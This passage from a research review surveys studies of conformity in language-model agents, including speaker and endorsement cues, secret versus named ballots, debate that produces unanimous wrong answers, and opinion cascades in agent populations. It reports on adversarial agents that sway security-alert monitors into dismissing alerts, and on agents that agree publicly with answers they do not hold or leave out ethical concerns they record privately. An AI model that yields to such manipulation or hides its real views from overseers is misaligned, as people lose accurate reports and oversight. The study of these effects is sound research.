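| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.1% | 42.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3% | 61.3% | 88.3% |
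| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 95.4% |

The panel raised the rate in all six models, by less than 4 points in three of them and by 15 to 30 points in the others. Qwen2.5-7B's rate had almost no room to rise. Numbered people increased harmful revision in Gemma and Llama and reduced it in the other four models, by as much as 31 points in Qwen2.5-7B. So a large effect doesn't require a speaker, but the speaker still matters a good deal.

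Most of the panel's effect comes from its introductory sentence. On questions where the model's first answer had a probability below 0.9, replacing the bare line with lines such as "Expert 1: The answer is X" added 1.9 points on average, and the introductory sentence about a panel of professors added another 8.8. The "Expert" tag alone raised harmful revision in only 13 of 41 model-dataset combinations. Unlike a one-word title, a panel of professors also implies that several qualified people considered the question.

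### Larger models and messages with reasons

These models are small by current standards, and they answered immediately after reading one block of text. Both probably increase the effect that remains without a speaker. In the study by Qu and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%. Nobody appears to have measured the effect without a speaker when models reason first.

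*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from larger models. One agent drafted an answer with reasons, and a second agent, which also received the paragraphs it needed to answer correctly, gave the final answer. The study used questions that the first agent got wrong and the second got right without the draft, then presented the same wrong draft to the second agent under different labels.

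| Model | No draft | Draft from a teammate | Draft from an unverified tool | Draft with no source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 26.6% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 8.6% |

The figures are shares of right answers that became wrong. Removing the teammate did not reduce this share for any model, and none of the differences between labels is statistically significant. Each model answered only 64 or 70 questions, so a single answer changes the share by about 1.5 percentage points. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, most equivalence tests put the difference between labels within 5 points. Kimi K2.6 changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

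This supports Hu and Qu's objection under more realistic conditions, although the rates are much lower. "Teammate" and "unverified tool" are also weak cues, because neither label includes information about how often the source is right. When Batra and colleagues varied a peer's stated track record but kept its argument fixed, the models' preferences shifted, so the result for teammates doesn't extend to every description of a source.

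The stated conclusion of a message has a separate effect even when the message also gives reasons. Gong and colleagues took correct drafts and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it, so the reasoning still supported the right answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer in 12 of 48 cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 13 of 51, and Kimi K2.6 in 3 of 49. None of the three models was clearly affected when the task was to write a database query.

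### What the floor means for peer endorsement

In the endorsement experiment by Bito and colleagues, the model reads "I prefer Apple" once in both conditions. The speaker is either agent_57 or an agent absent from the invented history. Let r₁ be the share of votes for the apple when agent_57 recommends it, r₂ the share when the unknown agent does, and r₀ the share when the same preference appears with no speaker. Then

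r₁ − r₂ = (r₁ − r₀) − (r₂ − r₀).

The floor r₀ cancels, so it cannot by itself explain why four of the six models voted with agent_57 more often. But this cancellation does not remove the prompt's other confounds, such as agent_57's familiar name.

The floor undercuts any claim based on r₁ alone. If a model voted for the apple 80% of the time after agent_57 recommended it, that would not mean that 80% of its votes showed social influence. Bito and colleagues mostly avoid this mistake because they compare conditions and describe the anonymous ballot as a baseline to subtract. The objection also doesn't apply to the gap between in-group and out-group majorities in the study by Soffer and colleagues, since that gap is a difference between conditions. It applies more to BenchForm's rates, which show that models abandon right answers after reading wrong ones, but not how much the six peers contributed.

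Even though r₀ cancels, it affects what the difference means. In this table of invented figures, endorsement has the same measured effect of 20 points in both cases:

| Possible explanation | No speaker | Unknown speaker | agent_57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement adds influence | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| An unknown speaker loses influence | 70% | 50% | 70% |

In the second case, colleagues' support only keeps agent_57 from being discounted as a stranger, and gives it no more influence than an unsigned sentence would have. This is a serious possibility because, in the single-line results, an assertion from one named speaker caused much less revision than the same assertion with no speaker. However, those questions had right answers, so "The answer is B" might be worth believing whoever said it. "I prefer Apple" only reports a preference, which may carry little weight if it isn't attributed to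 anyone.

To distinguish the two explanations, the experimenters could add a condition that keeps agent_57's history and the model's preference for the banana but replaces the recommendation with a line that mentions a preference for the apple without naming anyone. If models voted for the apple as often as they do for agent_57, endorsement would only be cancelling the stranger's disadvantage.

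## Social pressure or evidence: why a cue works

Four of the six models that Bito and colleagues tested voted with agent_57, the speaker whom peers had endorsed, more often than with a stranger. Bito and colleagues think models go along with a group much as people do to gain acceptance, and that a cue changes whom they go along with. Hu and Qu suggest models treat asserted text as evidence, and that a description of the source changes how much weight they give it.

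### What each account predicts

Bito and colleagues think that models show both normative conformity (agreeing to be accepted) and informational conformity (agreeing to be accurate). They think earlier studies mostly found the informational kind because the questions had right answers. Hu and Qu attribute most of the effect to informational conformity, but they call this one interpretation of their results. They use "conformity" only to name a pattern of changed answers.

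Neither paper uses the following formula, but it makes the disagreement precise. Let m₀ be the adoption margin before the model reads the speaker's opinion, and m the margin afterwards:

m = m₀ + e + t + v·s.

Here e is the weight of the opinion as evidence, t is the effect of wording alone, such as a familiar name or a repeated pattern, and s is the pull of agreeing with this speaker. That pull counts only if others will see the vote, so v is 1 for a named ballot and 0 for a secret one. For a question with two options and a source that is right with probability r, Bayes' rule gives e = ln(r/(1 − r)), which is about 2.2 for a source that is right nine times in ten and 0 for one that is right half the time.

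If endorsement works through pressure, it raises s, and its effect should disappear when the ballot is secret. If it works as evidence, it raises e, because colleagues' past support suggests that the speaker has good judgement. The effect should then persist under a secret ballot but shrink when the model has reason to doubt the speaker's judgement. If it works only as text, it raises t, and neither secrecy nor doubts about the speaker should change the effect much.

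### Votes that colleagues will see

The best evidence for social pressure comes from four other experiments by Bito and colleagues. Each uses the vote on fruit and compares two versions of a sentence in the prompt.

| Version expected to raise conformity | Other version | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|---|
| The ballot is named and everyone sees each vote | The ballot is secret | gpt-4o, gpt-4o-mini, gemini-2.5, llama-3.1-70b |
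| The vote will count in a performance review | The vote will not count in one | All except llama-3.1-8b |
| The colleagues are regular teammates who will keep working with the agent | They are temporary collaborators whom it will not work with again | gpt-4o, gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5.1, gemini-2.5 |
| The colleagues have seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting | They have not seen the room | All except llama-3.1-8b |

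The comparison between named and secret ballots most clearly separates social pressure from evidence. Only the sentence about the ballot changes, and it contains no information about the fruit, so a model choosing only by which fruit is better should choose the same way under both.

gpt-5.1 hardly responded to a named ballot, but its conformity rose substantially when the vote counted in a performance review. This fits the pressure account if being seen matters to that model only when it has consequences. The prompt doesn't mention what the reviewers want, though, so the model must have taken agreement with colleagues to be the safer choice.

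llama-3.1-70b is harder to interpret. Its conformity was already at 100% in the plain named ballot, so it had no room to rise. Yet Bito and colleagues also count it among the models that conformed more when the vote affected a review. If both statements are right, the promise that the vote would *not* count must have lowered its conformity. Reporting the plain named ballot alongside both versions would show which sentence moved each model.

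The teammates condition changes two things besides the prospect of meeting again. Regular teammates have worked with the agent before, so their opinions may seem better informed, and they belong to its team. Soffer and colleagues found that belonging to the same group, even a meaningless one, makes models more likely to follow a majority.

A small exploratory test in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) found no clear effect of social pressure. Four models cast 672 ballots on a proposal that carried a note about severe harm. Some prompts told the voter not to criticise the proposal, threatened the voter or its group, or offered a reward for silence, while others protected the voter from the consequences of speaking. None of the six planned comparisons showed a clear change in how often the models approved the proposal. The pressure was mostly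 aimed at what voters said rather than how they voted, so the result doesn't contradict the effect of a named ballot, but it suggests that threatening language alone may not change a vote.

The ballot results also fit poorly with a normative explanation of endorsement. Of the four models that responded to a named ballot, only gpt-4o and gemini-2.5 followed agent_57 more than the stranger. Gpt-5.1 and llama-3.1-8b also followed agent_57 more, but they responded little or not at all to a named ballot. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but sensitivity to being watched doesn't seem necessary for endorsement to work.

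### Two directions inside one model

Bito and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of conformity inside llama-3.1-70b. A model computes its output in a series of layers, each with its own activations. The researchers recorded these just before the model produced the first token of its answer, then subtracted the values for the secret ballot from those for the named one:

Δh = h(named) − h(secret).

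They calculated a similar difference between colleagues who had seen the room and colleagues who had not. Cosine similarity measures whether two such differences, a and b, point the same way:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a||b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the two changes was below zero up to about layer 25. It rose rapidly in the last five layers, where both changes affect the same choice between two fruits.

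Bito and colleagues suggest that the model may represent normative and informational conformity differently in its earlier layers, though they describe the analysis as ongoing. An obvious alternative explanation is that the difference comes from the wording of the prompts. One direction comes from changing a sentence about ballots and the other from changing a sentence about a room. Early layers stay fairly close to the words of the prompt, so two unrelated edits would probably produce different directions even if neither had anything to do with conformity.

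A better test would word each manipulation in several ways. If the model has a direction for social pressure, "everyone will see your vote" and "the minutes will list how each member voted" should produce similar differences, and both should be unlike the difference produced by saying that colleagues have seen the room. An irrelevant edit, such as changing the meeting date, would show how far apart two directions are when no conformity is involved.

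Even if social pressure has its own direction in a model's activations, that direction may not affect the vote. In Qwen3.5-9B, Batra and colleagues could usually read from the activations whether a peer was called a professor, although the title barely changed the model's answer. To show that the social-pressure direction matters, researchers would have to add it to the activations in a secret ballot and check whether the model then voted with its peers more often.

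### Text as evidence, weighed badly

Hu and Qu doubt that social pressure explains much, mainly because most of the harmful revision remained when they deleted the speaker. They also placed the wrong answer in sources that could exert little social pressure. Models changed 80.4% of their right answers when the wrong one appeared in a retrieved reference, about the same share as when it came from a panel of expert professors. The figure was 74.8% for an unknown webpage and 67.7% for a corrupted log.

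The evidence account predicts this order, since a reference deserves more trust than a corrupted log. But the effects are much too large for that account. A reader who knew that a log was corrupted would give it little weight, yet an answer attributed to a corrupted log had slightly more effect than the same answer with no source. Hu and Qu's models either weigh evidence very poorly or partly copy whatever answer the prompt contains, which would be an effect of the text alone.

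*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much weight models give each piece of information. The study gave nine models a clue of their own and the decisions of one to three colleagues, and told them how often each source was right. In the medical task, for example, a symptom pointed to the correct one of two diagnoses 66.7% of the time, and each colleague was right equally often. A model that combined the information perfectly would give every piece a weight of 1.

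The models did respond to evidence. With the weakest evidence that still favoured one option, they chose that option in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the task, and with stronger evidence they nearly always did. The weights varied by task:

| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight of the model's own clue | Weight of a colleague's decision | Accuracy implied by the colleague's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
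| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

Zhong and colleagues describe the weight of 1.55 in the legal task as "normative-like", because the models relied on colleagues more than the stated accuracy justified. The last column, calculated from their weights, makes it look less dramatic. If q is the stated accuracy and w the weight, the model behaves as if the colleague were right with probability

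1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^w).

The models treated colleagues who were right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time, and treated the more accurate colleagues as less accurate than stated. Even without social pressure, a model would show this pattern if it only partly used the stated figure and otherwise assumed that colleagues are right about 60% of the time. The tasks also differed in subject, so the effect may come from the legal subject matter rather than from uncertainty.

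The study did not vary whether the colleagues would see the model's decision, so it can't test the part of the social-pressure explanation that depends on being watched. Zhong et al. leave open whether the models reproduce patterns in human writing or agree because training rewarded agreeable answers, but they found no difference between human and AI colleagues and take this as a sign of the first.

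### What agents answer when nobody sees it

A person who agrees with a group only to avoid conflict should return to their own opinion when answering in private, but a person who takes the group's answer as evidence should still give that answer. Experiments on language models have found both patterns.

Yashwanth YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, placed 20 agents in a discussion and gave 16 of them a private opinion opposed to the group's apparent position. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these dissenters publicly went along with the group. This resembles normative conformity, but the models may instead have been playing a role. The prompt supplied the private opinion, as it did in the vote on fruit, and characters who hide their opinion in a tense meeting are common in fiction.

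The pattern reversed when the question was factual and the agents had no assigned opinion. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou et al., 2026), ten agents discussed a question for 16 rounds while up to three of them argued for the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents for its answer in a separate exchange hidden from its peers. With three agents pushing the false answer, the others gave it privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. When an agent still gave the true answer in private, it publicly endorsed the false one 2.3% of the time.

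When asked explicitly for their own view, the agents kept 86.4% of their false answers, so their private answers were not just summaries of the discussion. Hiding from the agents which earlier messages they had written made no difference.

This is strong evidence that peers can change a model's answer without pressure to agree in public. It doesn't show that models weighed the false answer as evidence. The private question included the recent discussion, with the repeated false claim, so an effect of the text alone would appear in private too. The agents also faced no vote or review, so the experiment gave them little reason to pretend to agree.

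The two results are compatible if the type of question matters. A claim about where a painter was born can be evidence, while a colleague's preference for apples is mainly information about the colleague. Agent_57's recommendation is more like the preference, which slightly favours the social pressure account.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked in agents' activations for a private view. They asked questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name Madrid as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to work out "Spain". Three scripted peers then all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome". In three of the four models, agents that switched to the peers' answer still represented the original intermediate fact more strongly than an unrelated one. This was true of all four models when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer.

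Ni and Zou use "silent dissent" only for the fact that remains represented, not for a belief or an opinion the agent is holding back. A model could work out "Spain" from the question and then output "Rome" because it treats its peers' answers as evidence, because it yields to pressure from them, or because "Rome" appears three times. In exploratory tests, strengthening the representation of "Spain" restored the agents' original answers in the two Qwen models but not in the others.

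Hiding the earlier answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in much more often. It gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own answer and on 89% when it saw only a note that it had submitted one. This supports Batra and colleagues' finding that text labelled as the agent's own has unusual influence.

### Endorsement under a secret ballot

Bito and colleagues tested endorsement only with a named ballot. Some models favoured an endorsed speaker when everyone could see the vote, but the experiment can't establish that this visibility caused the effect, so it doesn't support calling the effect normative.

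The missing experiment needs four conditions, in which either agent_57 or a stranger recommends the apple and the ballot is either named or secret. It would measure how much agent_57's advantage over the stranger shrinks when the ballot becomes secret. In the formula above, endorsement adds the changes in e, t and s under a named ballot but only the changes in e and t under a secret one, so subtracting the second from the first leaves the change in s. The table shows what each account predicts, with invented values for the advantage in adoption margin.

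| How endorsement works | Named ballot | Secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Only as pressure | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Only as evidence or text | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Partly as pressure | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Counting votes could give the wrong answer here. Suppose endorsement always adds 1 to the margin, and switching from a secret to a named ballot raises the stranger's share of votes from 50% to 90%. Then agent_57 would get 73% under the secret ballot, 23 points more than the stranger, but 96% under the named ballot, only 6 points more. Endorsement would seem to matter less under the named ballot even though its effect on the margin was the same. Experimenters should therefore compare margins where a model's probabilities are available, and otherwise choose questions on which vote shares are far from 0% and 100%.

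Experimenters should also check that the model has recognized that its vote is secret, for example by asking it afterwards who will see the vote. Many of the students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment had not understood that they were anonymous. For gpt-5.1, whose votes hardly change when the ballot is named, the experiment should vary the performance review instead of whether the ballot is named.

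To test whether the model treats a speaker's past influence as evidence or is only continuing the text, an experiment would have to change the history as well as make the ballot secret. It could add a note that agent_57's meeting time proved unworkable and that the group had to repaint the wall. The speaker would have been as prominent and popular at the time, but its judgement would look worse. If its advantage disappeared under both ballots, that would favour the evidence account. If the advantage stayed the same, the model would probably be following a familiar name or continuing a pattern.

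### Answers that come before the reasons

An agent's reasoning might show whether social pressure or evidence changed its answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether that reasoning comes early enough to explain the change. They took debate responses in which the agent had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning before the answer, and checked which option the model already considered most likely. They did the same for agents that had reconsidered the question without seeing any peers.

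| Model | Changed answers readable before any reasoning, with peers | Without peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half to two thirds of the changed answers were already the model's leading option after it read its peers' responses but before it wrote any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length left the gap between the two conditions unchanged at 47 points.

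Inserting reasoning about a different question cut the gap between the rates with and without peers to 4.6 points. The rate with peers fell only to 52.6%, while the rate without peers more than doubled to 48.0%. Much of the peers' effect therefore survived, although Batra and colleagues conclude that unrelated reasoning largely removes it. Unrelated reasoning may have made the agents less committed to their old answers, which would favour the new answer on questions with only two options.

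A model could respond to pressure or weigh evidence while reading, so early answers don't favour either account. The peers' reasons are more informative, and in Qwen3.5-9B they accounted for 69% of the combined effect of reasons and bare answers. The share was 60% in Gemma-4-E4B, and between 66% and 70% in all three models on questions about values. An agent that simply conformed would need only its peers' answers, so the large share from reasons points towards evidence, although reasons are also longer and often reveal the answer.

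Written reasoning can be useful. Between a third and a half of the changes made with peers could not yet be detected when the agent started writing, and Qu and colleagues found that models abandoned far fewer right answers when asked to reason step by step. But an agent's explanation is poor evidence of why it changed its mind. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify wrong answers adopted after reading the expert panel, 76.4% of the explanations relied on the content of the question and only 22.5% on other people or a consensus.

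Public reasons can also omit concerns that an agent records elsewhere. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, each voter filled in a private field for ethical concerns and gave its colleagues a public reason. When resources were fatally scarce, the share of voters that recorded a concern privately but used no moral language in public rose by 18.8 points if the models were allowed to reason first. This figure comes from a keyword search, so it measures wording and doesn't show that the agents intended to conceal their concerns.

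A reader can still check whether an agent's argument for supplier B is sound. The developer would have to rerun the agent with the same arguments, but without the record of past support, to find out whether the argument or agent_57's popularity produced the vote.

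## From one changed vote to the group's decision

Bito and colleagues measured only individual votes in the agent_57 experiment, so they did not find out whether the endorsed speaker's fruit would have won. A cue can reverse a group's decision by changing only a few votes, or change many without affecting the decision, depending largely on how close the vote is and whether the agents change their minds together.

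### Twenty voters and one cue

In this invented example, 20 agents choose between A and B. Twelve prefer A and eight prefer B, so B needs three more votes for a majority of 11. A cue favouring the speaker who recommends B raises each A voter's chance of switching from 10% to 30%. The B voters don't switch.

If each A voter switches independently with probability p, B wins with probability

P(B wins) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 3 to 12,

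where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 12 voters. If the voters are identical and always switch together, B wins with probability p. The table also includes a more lopsided group, in which 16 agents prefer A and B needs seven of them.

| Starting split | Chance that an A voter switches | B wins if voters switch independently | B wins if they switch together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 8 | 10% | 11% | 10% |
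| 12 to 8 | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| 16 to 4 | 10% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 16 to 4 | 30% | 18% | 30% |

In the close vote, a 20-point change in individual behaviour changes the result by 64 points when voters switch independently, but by only 20 points when they switch together. In the lopsided vote, by contrast, at a switching rate of 10%, independent voters almost never overturn a majority of 16, while voters who switch together do so one time in ten, because a large majority gives no protection when all its members switch at once.

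Copies of one model that read the same cue are closer to the last column. They have the same weights and nearly the same context, so a cue that changes one copy's vote will probably change the others. At temperature 0, a switching rate of 30% means that the cue switches every A voter on three decisions in ten and none on the other seven.

Sampling at a higher temperature makes the agents somewhat more independent, but their probabilities of switching still rise and fall together from one decision to the next. Suppose each A voter has a 50% chance of switching on half of all decisions and a 10% chance on the other half, which still averages 30%. B wins about 98% of the first kind and 11% of the second, or 55% overall, which is between the two columns. A group built from different models would be more independent, since not every model in the endorsement experiment favoured agent_57.

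### What debate does to a first vote

To measure how debate changes the group's decision, Batra and colleagues compared the majority answer after three rounds of debate with the majority of the three agents' first answers. They also compared how often all three agents ended on the same wrong answer after debate and after solitary reflection.

| Model | Accuracy, debate minus first vote | Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection | Unanimous endings after a 2–1 split that kept the majority's answer |
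|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points | +7.4 points | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points | 83% |

On questions where every agent gave a readable answer, debate improved accuracy by about a point or less, and Llama's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Across all questions the measured gain is three points, mostly because the agents' first answers were more often unreadable than their later ones, and unreadable answers counted as wrong.

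The increase in unanimous wrong answers is larger and appears in every model. In Llama, they rose from 11.8% of questions under reflection to 19.2% under debate. A person who sees all three agents agree has no warning of the mistake, whereas a 2–1 split would at least show disagreement.

Debate mostly spread whatever answer already had two supporters. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups became unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection. Among unanimous Qwen and Gemma groups, those that ended on a right answer had kept the first majority's answer about as often as those that ended on a wrong one. Among unanimous Llama groups, 80% of those that ended on a wrong answer had kept the first majority's answer, compared with 64% of those that ended on a right one.

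The debates included no titles or track records. Batra and colleagues tested those cues only on single answers. Still, the debate results suggest what would happen if a cue changed one agent's mind early. If that change turned a 2–1 majority for the right answer into a 2–1 majority for the wrong one, further debate would probably make the error unanimous more often than it would correct it. However, the majorities in this study formed without cues, and an agent that had switched because of a title might defend its answer less well.

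A group would also have little time to recover. After the first exchange, 90% of the Qwen groups, 88% of the Gemma groups and 70% of the Llama groups never changed another answer. When Llama agents reflected alone, only 14% of groups settled that early.

### Effective independent voters

A majority vote corrects errors only if the voters make different ones. Batra and colleagues measured this with the number of *effective independent voters*, the number of independent voters whose majority would correct errors as well as the actual group does. For three agents it is

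n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question. It has the same form as the effective sample size for repeated votes on one prompt. If the agents' errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the group counts as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and it counts as one.

On questions where the agents had first disagreed, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of 0.90 to 0.97. Agents that reflected alone for as long were still equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters.

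By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous. Agents that always agree are always right or wrong together, so n_eff has to be close to 1, even if every debate ends in the right answer. A low n_eff means that the three final answers should not be counted as three separate confirmations. It does not by itself mean that debate made the group worse. The final answer may draw on all three first answers and so be better than a single agent's.

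The error rates are more direct evidence of harm. After twelve rounds on these disputed questions, Qwen groups agreed on a wrong answer 40% of the time under debate and 21% under reflection. This comparison includes only about 45 groups, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

### How many peers it takes to sway a representative

When a single representative decides, the group doesn't vote, but the number of peers on each side still matters. Ko and colleagues told between zero and five of the representative's five peers to argue for the same wrong answer, while the rest answered honestly. The table shows the representative's accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions about race and ethnicity.

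| Representative | 0 misleading peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 63.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.1% | 94.2% | 71.8% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |

Ko and colleagues conclude that most models withstand one or two misleading peers but fail once these peers form a majority, at three of five. This is a fair summary of their results, but the point of failure varies by model and task. On these questions, GPT-4o lost 10 points with the third misleading peer and 41 with the fourth. On the questions about race and ethnicity that the text did answer, Qwen2.5-14B had already fallen from 91% to 73% with the second. The reasoning model o4-mini, which faced GPT-4o peers, was no more resistant than GPT-4o and lost more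 accuracy with three misleading peers.

Some of this failure may come from the representative following its instructions. It was prompted to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses, and its instructions described the task as combining their views into one conclusion. Simply reporting the majority view would roughly satisfy that prompt. The decline might come later or be gentler if the representative were told to solve the problem and treat the responses as optional advice.

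This experiment varied the number of misleading peers and identified them only by the word "agent" and a number. It still shows that a cue that wins over one peer hardly matters if that peer is the first to support the wrong answer, but may matter a great deal if that peer is the third or fourth.

### When a large group gets stuck

In larger populations, small shifts can build on one another. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents choosing between two opposed opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read all the others' current opinions and stated which of the two it supported. The agent had no memory and did not see its own earlier choice. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

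Let L be opinion A's lead, (N_A − N_B)/N, which is 1 if everybody supports A and −1 if everybody supports B. For almost all models and opinion pairs, the chance that an agent chose A followed one curve:

P(A) = ½ {tanh[β(L + h)] + 1}.

Here β is the strength of the pull towards the majority and h is the model's own bias towards A. The formula gives log-odds of 2β(L + h) in favour of A, which are on the same scale as the adoption margin. With β = 2 and no bias, an agent chooses A 69% of the time when it sees A ahead by 30 to 20, and 92% of the time when it sees A ahead by 40 to 10.

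If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough, a group can settle on either opinion and stay there. With Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to the first. When 45 of the 50 agents started with the second, nearly every group stayed with it. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up with renewables, whatever the starting split. Groups could settle on either opinion for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

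De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved the group of 50 to the other opinion, and the change lasted after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 did not produce a lasting change. De Marzo and colleagues report that a share of adversarial agents below 10% was sometimes enough, but in the gender example the stubborn agents made up 41% of all agents present.

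Only numbers varied here. The agents' names were random strings that changed at every step, so no speaker could acquire a reputation. Hiding each agent's earlier opinion from it probably also made the groups' opinions easier to change, because models give a lot of weight to text labelled as their own.

### When a group recovers

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) found that groups recovered on average. The 12 agents, all copies of Llama-3.1-8B, monitored security alerts and chose whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it to a human. They met in pairs, chose without seeing their partner's current choice, and remembered their last five meetings. The prompt told the agents to conform by rewarding them for matching their partners. The researchers then replaced some agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert.

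The honest agents' average probability of dismissing a deliberately borderline alert was 60.6% with two adversaries, 65.8% with four and 68.5% with five. Magistrali and Shani had predicted each figure to within a percentage point, using only records of how the agents responded to one another before any attack. When they replaced six adversaries with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, the average returned to near its original level. Individual groups still fluctuated. In a related test, the researchers removed the adversaries from four groups, and all four later went back to mostly dismissing the alert for a time.

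The two studies are more consistent than their results suggest. A group has two stable states only if its members respond steeply enough to a change in the majority. In the formula from De Marzo and colleagues, the steepest slope, β, must exceed 1. Magistrali and Shani's upper estimate for the equivalent slope was 0.904, just below that threshold, although the margin of error extends above 1. Llama-3.1-8B also recovered from every starting split on the gender question in the other study. Whether a temporary cue has a lasting effect may therefore depend on the model and the question, so a single successful or failed attack is weak evidence about other groups.

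Magistrali and Shani's adversaries did have a title. In one condition they gave an expert-style argument attributed to a senior analyst, and in another they dismissed the alert without an argument. The comparison cannot show what the title contributed, because the argument varied while the role stayed the same. Letting honest agents see one another's reasons sometimes helped, but it did not reliably prevent adversaries from capturing the group. On a similar alert, an attack raised dismissals by 21 points when reasons were hidden and had almost no effect when they were visible.

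Their results also show that extrapolating from one agent to a group is risky. When agents judged alone, their dismissal rates for two of the alerts differed by about 4 percentage points. In groups with hidden reasons, the difference was 28 points in the opposite direction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a similar reversal, in which a Llama model that individually preferred one word of a pair converged on the other in groups of six or more. A cue that adds votes for B when a model votes alone might therefore have a different effect when agents respond to one another.

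### Committed minorities and connections

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* that a small group of agents that never gives way can sometimes overturn an established convention. They started with populations of 24 or 48 agents that had all adopted the same one of two names. They then added agents committed to the other name and looked for the smallest share that could make the rest switch within 30 rounds. The agents had no titles or records, so the influence came from persistence and numbers.

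A few stubborn agents can also keep a group from agreeing, even if they don't persuade it. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn barely moved the population's average opinion. But the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0% in a Llama model and from 91.4% to 9.9% in a Mistral model, with smaller declines in other models. The effect on the group's decision depends on the decision rule. A majority vote might give the same result as before, but a rule requiring unanimity could leave the group without a decision.

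That study also found that the shape of the network explained almost none of the variation in where a population ended up. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) instead tests position within the network, placing committed agents at the best-connected points, at the least-connected points or at random. A well-connected agent reaches more readers, but those readers are not told that it is well connected, so its advantage comes from exposure rather than from a speaker cue.

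Connections also determine how much one agent's error matters. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge whether 448 real claims were true. In a star network, six agents reported to a central one that decided for the group. In a ring, each agent exchanged judgements with a few neighbours over up to ten rounds, and in a complete network with all the others. A formula combined the judgements:

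s = [αp₀y₀ + (1 − α) Σ pⱼyⱼ] / [αp₀ + (1 − α) Σ pⱼ].

Here y₀ is the agent's own judgement (1 for false, 0 for true), p₀ is its stated confidence, and yⱼ and pⱼ are the same for each neighbour. The agent calls the claim false if s is at least 0.5. α sets how much the agent relies on its own judgement. At α = 0.75, its judgement counts as much as those of three equally confident neighbours, so five of the six outer agents must oppose the central agent to overrule it.

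With GPT-4o, the agent at the centre of the star was right 69% of the time when the formula gave no weight to its own judgement (α = 0), 82% at α = 0.75 and 77% when the formula gave no weight to the other agents (α = 1). Some independence therefore seems to help, although Han and colleagues report standard errors of up to 9 points, which are large compared with these differences. At α = 0.75, GPT-4o agents with two neighbours took 5.1 rounds to agree, compared with 3.4 for agents connected to all six others. Han and colleagues warn that denser connections also make it easier for a group to agree confidently on a wrong answer.

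The study varied the agents' connections and self-reliance. Stated confidence is its closest equivalent to a speaker cue, but a formula turned that confidence into a weight, and the comparison without weights removed both confidence and α. The study doesn't show how a model would respond to reading that another agent was sure, or that others had backed that agent before.

### Adding a speaker cue to a population

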